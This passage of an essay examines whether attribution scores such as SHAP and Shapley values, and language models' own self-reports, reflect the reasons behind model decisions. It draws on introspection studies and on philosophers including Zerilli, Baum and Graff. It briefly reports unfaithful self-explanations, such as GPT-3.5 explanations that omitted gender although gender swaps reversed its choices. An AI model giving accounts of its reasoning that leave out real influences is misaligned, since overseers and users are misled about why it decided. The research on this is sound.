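In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) looked closely at two features of Lending Club loans. The SHAP values for a loan's sub-grade, a rating of its risk, broadly agreed with the models' own reports. All three models also reported that a higher debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely, but for Gemma 2 9B, high ratios had positive SHAP values. A conventional model trained on the loan records showed the same negative relationship that Gemma reported, so Gemma may have described borrowers correctly but not its own predictions.

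But the SHAP values might also be at fault. They came from four random feature orders for each applicant and five reference cases, which makes individual scores rough, although using 250 applicants reduces the noise somewhat. The data also include both a loan's grade and its sub-grade. Replacing one and keeping the other can produce a loan with grade A and sub-grade F2, which can't exist, and nobody knows how a language model treats such a record.

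### Tests from 2026

A model's reports might improve if researchers train it on the results of experiments on itself. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, using ablation, among other methods. They removed part of a prompt, such as a hint about the answer, and recorded whether and how the model's answer changed. They then trained a copy of the model to predict the result from the original prompt.

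Models trained on tens of thousands of examples generally learned to explain themselves better than other models learned to explain them. The fullest comparison was on a different task, describing what internal features of Llama 3.1 8B respond to. A copy of that model scored 76 out of 100, and the unrelated Qwen3 8B scored 70. But two close relatives of Llama 3.1 8B scored 77, so the advantage may come from similar internals rather than from being the same model.

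Training of this kind can make a model's reports about ablation more accurate, but the reports would have the same limits as ablation. A model trained this way and asked about a coerced promise should say that removing the promise would change nothing, which is correct but also true of a fact the model ignores.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) examined a popular test of whether models have access to their own internal states. They altered the internal activity of OLMo 3 32B while it read one of nine sentences, then asked it to identify that sentence. In the most favourable setting, the fully pretrained model was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. When they altered the activity a few layers later, accuracy fell to 37.7%.

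A simple linear classifier trained on the model's activity found the altered sentence 98.3% of the time early in the model's training, when the model itself was still guessing. The classifier did much better than chance even on a network with random weights. The location of the alteration was therefore easy to detect, and a model could report it without any general ability to inspect its own computations. The test doesn't measure whether a model knows which considerations weighed in a choice, and how heavily, which is a much more demanding kind of self-knowledge.

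### When a report and a score disagree

Suppose a language model works exactly like the assistant, and the user asks it how much the coerced promise mattered. The model replies that the promise counted for nothing because somebody forced the user to make it. The promise's Shapley value is 3, so the model's report and the score disagree, but both are correct. The report accurately describes the formula, and the score averages over cases in which there was no threat.

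A model's report can also agree with its attribution scores and still misdescribe the model. If the model had replied that the promise counted somewhat in favour of going and the threat counted equally against it, the reply would have matched the Shapley values of 3 and −3, but it would have described the other assistant, which computes 3P − 3D − 4C.

A mismatch therefore doesn't by itself show that the model's report is wrong. The score may be noisy, use an unsuitable baseline or depend on combinations that can't occur. The report may repeat what people usually say about such choices, or describe something other than what the score measures. A better check is to work out what the score and the report each imply about a changed case, then run the model on that case. In the example, running the model with a threat but no promise would show whether the threat is only a disabler.

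Some mismatches are stronger evidence against a model's report than others. GPT-3.5's explanations never mentioned gender, but swapping the candidates' genders reversed its usual choice. That result doesn't depend on any rule for dividing credit, so the explanations must have left out something that affected the choice. When an explanation cites something that has little effect on its own, as Claude's did with the vital signs, the model may still have used it along with other clues that were sufficient without it. The disagreements in the financial studies are even harder to interpret, because the question was ambiguous and the SHAP values were rough.

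Plunkett and colleagues' method can be used to test reports and scores together, because the researchers choose the rule that the model learns. They used only additive rules, but one could also train a model to disregard coerced promises and then ask it what the promise and the threat each did. A correct answer would have to be more than a list of weights, because separate weights for the promise and the threat can't describe that rule.

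## Whether an attribution score is the weight of a reason

Suppose an interviewer rates a candidate 5 points higher than he would have if she had no experience, so an ablation score of 5 for her experience is correct. He gives 2 of those points because he thinks experience helps people do the job. The other 3 come from his good mood after talking with her about the work, and he doesn't notice that the mood affected his rating. Her experience raised the rating by 5 points, but he seems to have weighed it as a reason for only 2 of them.

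### Influence and reasons

The interviewer's good mood is one of the reasons why the rating was high, but it isn't a reason for which he gave that rating. Sandis explains that machines certainly have reasons of the first kind. A machine's programming is the "structuring" cause of its behaviour, and its surroundings supply the "triggering" cause. He thinks it matters whether machines can also have reasons of the second kind, because if they are going to make important decisions for us, they should make them for reasons.

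Other philosophers describe this further ingredient similarly. Schlosser, in *Taking Something as a Reason for Action*, argues that acting for a reason involves taking something as a reason. Singh, in *Acting and Believing Under the Guise of Normative Reasons*, holds that people act on motivating reasons under the guise of normative ones, meaning roughly that the consideration seems to them a good reason.

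So experience is the interviewer's reason only if it influences his rating, he takes it to count in the candidate's favour, and it influences the rating because he takes it that way. The 3 points from his good mood fail the last condition, even though he thinks experience counts in her favour. An attribution score measures only the influence. Nothing in the assistant's formula, 6P(1 − D) − 4C, obviously corresponds to taking the promise to favour going, unless multiplying P by 6 is enough.

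### The case for saying that models have reasons

*Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (Zerilli, 2022) relies on Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The easiest way to predict a chess computer's next move is to assume that it knows the rules and wants to win. Zerilli thinks one can do the same with a network that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending. Its "beliefs" include the facts about a prisoner and the generalisations it learned in training. For example, it might classify prisoners as high-risk if they are over 21 and their offence rates above 8 out of 10 for seriousness, or if they have many past offences or a record of bad behaviour at any age. One could then predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence rated 7 will get a low score.

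Zerilli claims only that the network has something that plays the same role as beliefs in predicting its behaviour, not that it literally has beliefs. He concedes that its desires are rather trivial, since its goal is just to assign the scores it assigns.

One of Zerilli's examples comes from LIME, a method that explains a single output of a model by fitting a simpler model to its outputs for similar inputs. LIME revealed that a network was using snow to tell wolves from huskies, because the wolf pictures in its training data generally had snow in them. Zerilli restates this as an argument: snow indicates a wolf, this picture has snow in it, so it shows a wolf. Anyone can see that this is a bad reason, even without understanding the network. He points out that we accept similar explanations from people. If a council bans tall buildings to protect nearby parks, we can judge the decision without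 scanning the councillors' brains.

Zerilli thinks an explanation in this form is often good enough if it also predicts what the system does. Attribution scores don't always meet that standard, since income can have a score of 30 whether more income would help, hurt or make no difference. An explanation can also predict a model's output well without giving the model's reasons. Zerilli considers a model that uses criminal history and age but not race, which is correlated with both. An explanation that cited race might predict the model's scores well, and he calls such an explanation valuable but "in some measure misleading". It would be useful evidence about the model's effects, but race can't have been one of the model's reasons.

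*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) is more specific about what an explanation should contain. It imagines a manager, Herbert, who thinks an applicant called April should be on the shortlist, while a hiring system recommends excluding her. His reasons are good but not conclusive. Unless he knows the system's reasons, he can't tell whether it detected something he missed or is biased against her, and either decision will be arbitrary. He needs to know which facts the system counted for and against April, how strongly, and which facts it used to disable, weaken or strengthen others.

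Baum and colleagues propose a functional view of motivating reasons, on which a system's reasons are the pieces of information that play a certain role in determining its output, whether or not the system is aware of them.

Most attribution scores don't separate the different roles that one fact can play in a choice. In one example, April went to Yale, but only because her mother bribed the university. The system treats the bribe as a disabler, so Yale no longer counts in April's favour, and also as a reason against her, because it suggests a lack of integrity. Herbert agrees that the bribe disables Yale, but he thinks it also counts in her favour, because it shows that her family is rich and well connected. He has to separate the bribe's two roles to find out where he and the system disagree.

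With made-up numbers, the system might compute 4Y(1 − B) − 2B, where Y stands for Yale and B for the bribe. The Shapley values are 2 for Yale and −4 for the bribe, the same as for a system that computes 2Y − 4B, in which the bribe disables nothing. Baum and colleagues make a similar point about counterfactual explanations. If Herbert learns that the system would have recommended April without the bribe, he still can't tell whether the bribe was a disabler, a reason against her or both. They say that LIME's explanations are not reason explanations, though they can be a good starting point for them. So even philosophers who think that models have motivating reasons needn't treat an attribution score as the weight of such a reason.

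### Graff's reply

Graff (2025) argues in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* that Zerilli and Baum and colleagues are mistaken whichever of the two main kinds of view one takes about what it is to explain an action by the agent's reasons.

On causal and dispositional views, an agent's reasons depend on the states that cause the action or dispose the agent to do it. Graff objects that it's unclear how such states of a black-box model could ground the normative attitudes that motivating reasons involve. The wolf classifier, for example, has a state that raises the score for "wolf" when there is snow. A person who took snow as evidence of a wolf would normally stop doing so on learning that the photographer looked for wolves only in winter, but we can't tell the classifier this. Retraining could remove its reliance on snow, but that would change the disposition from outside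 without giving the classifier any grounds for changing it.

On interpretative views, a reason explanation shows what made the decision look good to the decision-maker. Graff infers that whoever gives the explanation must be able to answer normative why-questions accurately, and that the decision-maker must have recognisable concerns and beliefs. Suppose a loan officer refuses an application because of the applicant's debts. If the applicant asks why debt should count against her, the officer can reply that people with large debts often miss payments and that the bank needs its money back. She can't get an answer from a SHAP score of −30 for debt. A data scientist could add that indebted applicants defaulted more often in the training data, but this wouldn't show that the model cared about repayment. Zerilli's concession about trivial desires is a problem here, because a goal of assigning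 whatever scores one assigns doesn't make any particular score look sensible.

Graff concludes that these methods are better seen as giving other kinds of explanation, such as causal ones, and that talk of reasons may create false expectations and lead users to rely on models too much.

Part of this dispute is about the term "motivating reason", which Baum and colleagues say they use loosely. Herbert can benefit from a list of the system's reasons and disablers even if the system has no normative attitudes, because he can judge for himself whether a bribe ought to count against April. But Graff's worry about over-reliance still applies, because if Herbert thinks the system has reasons in the full sense, he may defer to it as he would to a colleague who had thought carefully about April's application.

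*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* makes a separate objection to Zerilli's comparison with human decisions, arguing that human and AI decision-making are not equally opaque. When people give a reason for a decision, they often try to act consistently with it afterwards, which makes the reason a better guide to what they will do. Calculating a SHAP score has no such effect on a classifier.

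Schmidt, Baum and colleagues develop the opposing view further in *The Reasons of AI Systems*. Their starting point is that people rely on AI systems because these systems perform well, and they argue that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by its practical reasons. In the earlier paper, Baum and colleagues describe a system that works well as one that responds to normative reasons across a broad range of situations, and not by luck.

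However, working well doesn't seem to be enough for having motivating reasons. Watkins (2024), in *Reasons for Non-Agents*, argues that there are normative reasons even for smoke detectors to sound when exposed to smoke. If so, a good smoke detector reliably does what it has reason to do, but few people would conclude that it takes smoke to favour sounding the alarm. Anyone who thinks AI systems have motivating reasons therefore has to say what these systems have that a smoke detector lacks, such as the ability to combine many considerations or to adjust how much each counts.

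### Models that deliberate in words

Graff's 2025 argument is about explaining the classifications of black-box models. The inner workings of language models are also hard to interpret, but these models can discuss their answers. If someone asks one why debt should count against an applicant, it can reply as the loan officer did and answer further questions about that reply. So a language model can at least attempt to meet Graff's interpretative condition. It is still unclear whether its answers are accurate and whether they express any concerns the model has.

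In the experiments on self-reports, models reported the weights they used in choices fairly accurately, especially after training, but their explanations sometimes left out influences such as gender or wealth. People's reports are also imperfect, but we don't conclude that people lack reasons. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, call a similar inference about AI the "performance-existence fallacy", where someone concludes from a system's poor performance at something that it can't do it at all. They argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from ordinary observations, such as that it answers questions, and add assumptions about how mental capacities depend on one another. Someone who doubts that ChatGPT has reasons will probably reject the first step and say that it only produces text that looks like answers.

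Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn against another shortcut, the "redescription fallacy" of inferring that a language model can only predict the next token from the fact that its initial training rewarded next-token prediction. They point out that developers train models further for other purposes, and that a training goal doesn't completely describe what the trained system does. They recommend careful behavioural experiments and studies of models' internal mechanisms. These methods seem right for studying how considerations influence models and how models represent them, but it's less clear what experiment would show that a model takes a consideration to favour something.

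Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, follows Robert Brandom in thinking that a system can be a rational agent, however complex its network, if it can play the game of giving and asking for reasons. A classifier doesn't play this game, even if someone calculates its SHAP scores. A language model might, but presumably it has to hold itself to the reasons it gives as well as produce a good defence when asked. It fails to do this if it says that coerced promises don't bind and then advises the next user to keep a coerced promise.

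*Against Coercion* (2026) uses a weaker standard from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. An agent is weakly reasons-responsive if, in at least one other situation, it would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and act accordingly. The paper says that current language models arguably show some responsiveness of this kind. But if a change in behaviour is enough, even the assistant's formula meets the standard, since removing the threat can change its advice. Only the requirement that the agent recognise the reason can exclude the formula, and critics can then ask what recognition involves.

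Graff's dissertation, *Decision-makers without Reasons* (2026), extends his scepticism to current and foreseeable AI systems. He suggests that they don't have moral reasons because they don't share our "form of life", Wittgenstein's phrase for the shared practices and ways of living that give our words their point. He also argues that we can't trust them to respond to morally important features in a wide range of situations, because they lack an uncodified skill for seeing those features, though they may manage in limited domains. The first argument is hard to assess by testing models, since a model could pass every test without sharing our form of life. It also covers only moral reasons, so a model without them might still have a reason for a chess move.

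Part of the question is easier to test in models that deliberate in words. Suppose a language model writes, "She promised under threat, so the promise doesn't bind her", and advises staying at home. A researcher can measure the threat's total influence by deleting it from the prompt and seeing whether the advice changes. The researcher can also keep the threat in the prompt, replace the model's sentence with "a promise is a promise", and let the model continue. If the advice changes, the model's stated view of the threat was influencing its choice. If it doesn't, the threat may have had its effect in some other way, as the interviewer's good mood did, or the advice may never have depended on that sentence.

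This separates something like the interviewer's 2 points from his other 3. The separation may not be exact because the two routes can interact. For example, a model might reconsider the threat after someone edits its reasoning. The experiment also doesn't show that the sentence expresses an attitude. But a consideration that influences the choice through the model's own view of why it matters is a much better candidate for the model's reason than one that merely has a high attribution score.

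### Neurons as reasons

In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Levin Hornischer and Hannes Leitgeb treat each neuron as a reason for believing various propositions, rather than asking which inputs were the model's reasons. They start with a finite set of possible situations. For a network that reads handwritten digits, a situation is an image together with its correct label. A neuron's reasons vector lists its activation in each situation. The activation is how strongly the neuron supports that situation being the actual one.

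To find out how strongly the neuron speaks for a proposition, such as "the image shows a 3", one starts with some probability for each situation. One multiplies each probability by e raised to the neuron's activation in that situation, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The strength of the neuron x for proposition A, relative to the starting beliefs b, is

strength = ½ log [ (odds of A after updating on x) / (odds of A before) ].

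Apart from the factor of ½, this is Nair's measure of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. In one of their examples, a neuron has a strength of 2.36 for "the image shows a 3", which multiplies the odds of a 3 by about 112.

The theory has two notions of strength, and only one is additive. If one reason speaks directly for a proposition B with strength β, and another speaks directly for a compatible proposition C with strength γ, then by axiom the two together speak for "B and C" with strength β + γ. The formula above gives strengths inferred relative to beliefs, and these need not add. In the following example, the four situations start out equally likely.

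| Situation | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 3 with a flat top | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A 3 with a round top | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strength for "it is a 3" | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

The direct strengths add in each of the first four rows. But the strengths for "it is a 3" sum to 1.43, while the two neurons together have a strength of only 1. The strengths also depend on the starting beliefs. The first neuron has a strength of 0 for someone who has already ruled out flat-topped 3s. So how much a reason matters can depend on what else one believes, even though the theory has an additive foundation.

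Hornischer and Leitgeb trained LeNet, a classic network for recognising digits, to over 99% accuracy and calculated its neurons' strengths from 1,024 test images. Strengths were generally low in early layers and higher in later ones. The researchers then altered 20 neurons in a hidden layer and looked at how this affected the network's answers.

- For images of a given digit, they took the 20 neurons that spoke most strongly against that digit and pushed their activations in the opposite direction. The network stopped giving the right answer every time, for every digit except 1.
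- For images of other digits, they took the 20 neurons that spoke most strongly for a chosen digit and altered them similarly, but by more. The network switched to the chosen digit about 60% of the time, for all but three of the digits.

The second result is better evidence. Disturbing 20 neurons heavily enough might make a network answer wrongly regardless of what those neurons do, but it is unlikely to produce one particular answer so often by accident.

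These interventions are important because the strengths alone don't show that the network uses a neuron. They are calculated by comparing the neuron's activation with the correct labels, so a neuron with identical activations in two networks would have the same strength in both, even if the later layers of one didn't use it. A strength of 2.36 is also a general weight calculated over many images, not the amount the neuron contributed to one answer.

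The theory assumes as an axiom that direct strengths add, and treating a neuron's activation as a direct strength is a choice about how to apply the theory. Hornischer and Leitgeb prove that the axioms determine the theory's models up to a multiplicative constant, so anyone who accepts the axioms can choose little about the numbers except the unit. Someone who thinks that heat and rain don't add as reasons could still reject the axioms. But adding is less restrictive here than in the additive model of reasons, because each strength belongs to a complete situation. A neuron could have an activation of 6 for a free promise and 0 for a coerced one, much like Tucker's embedded weights, and direct strengths would still add.

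The theory also covers only reasons for belief. Applying it to the promise example would require treating a reason to go as evidence that one ought to go, which is controversial. The theory does avoid one of Graff's difficulties, because it clearly explains why a neuron's activity should count in favour of "it is a 3". The neuron tends to be more active when the image shows a 3. But that explains why somebody who could see the neuron would have a reason to believe the image shows a 3. A thermometer's readings could have a reasons vector too, and they would strongly support the proposition that it is warm. They give the person reading the thermometer a reason to believe it is warm, but nobody would say that the thermometer believes it for that reason.

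In his dissertation, Graff denies that AI systems have moral reasons, but he develops a "numeric default logic" that assigns numbers to propositions and to defeasible rules of inference so that a system can aggregate reasons. The logic can also represent higher-order reasons, and he sketches how a system could learn the numbers by the same method that trains neural networks. On his view, a program could weigh considerations with the right numbers and still lack the reasons those numbers represent.
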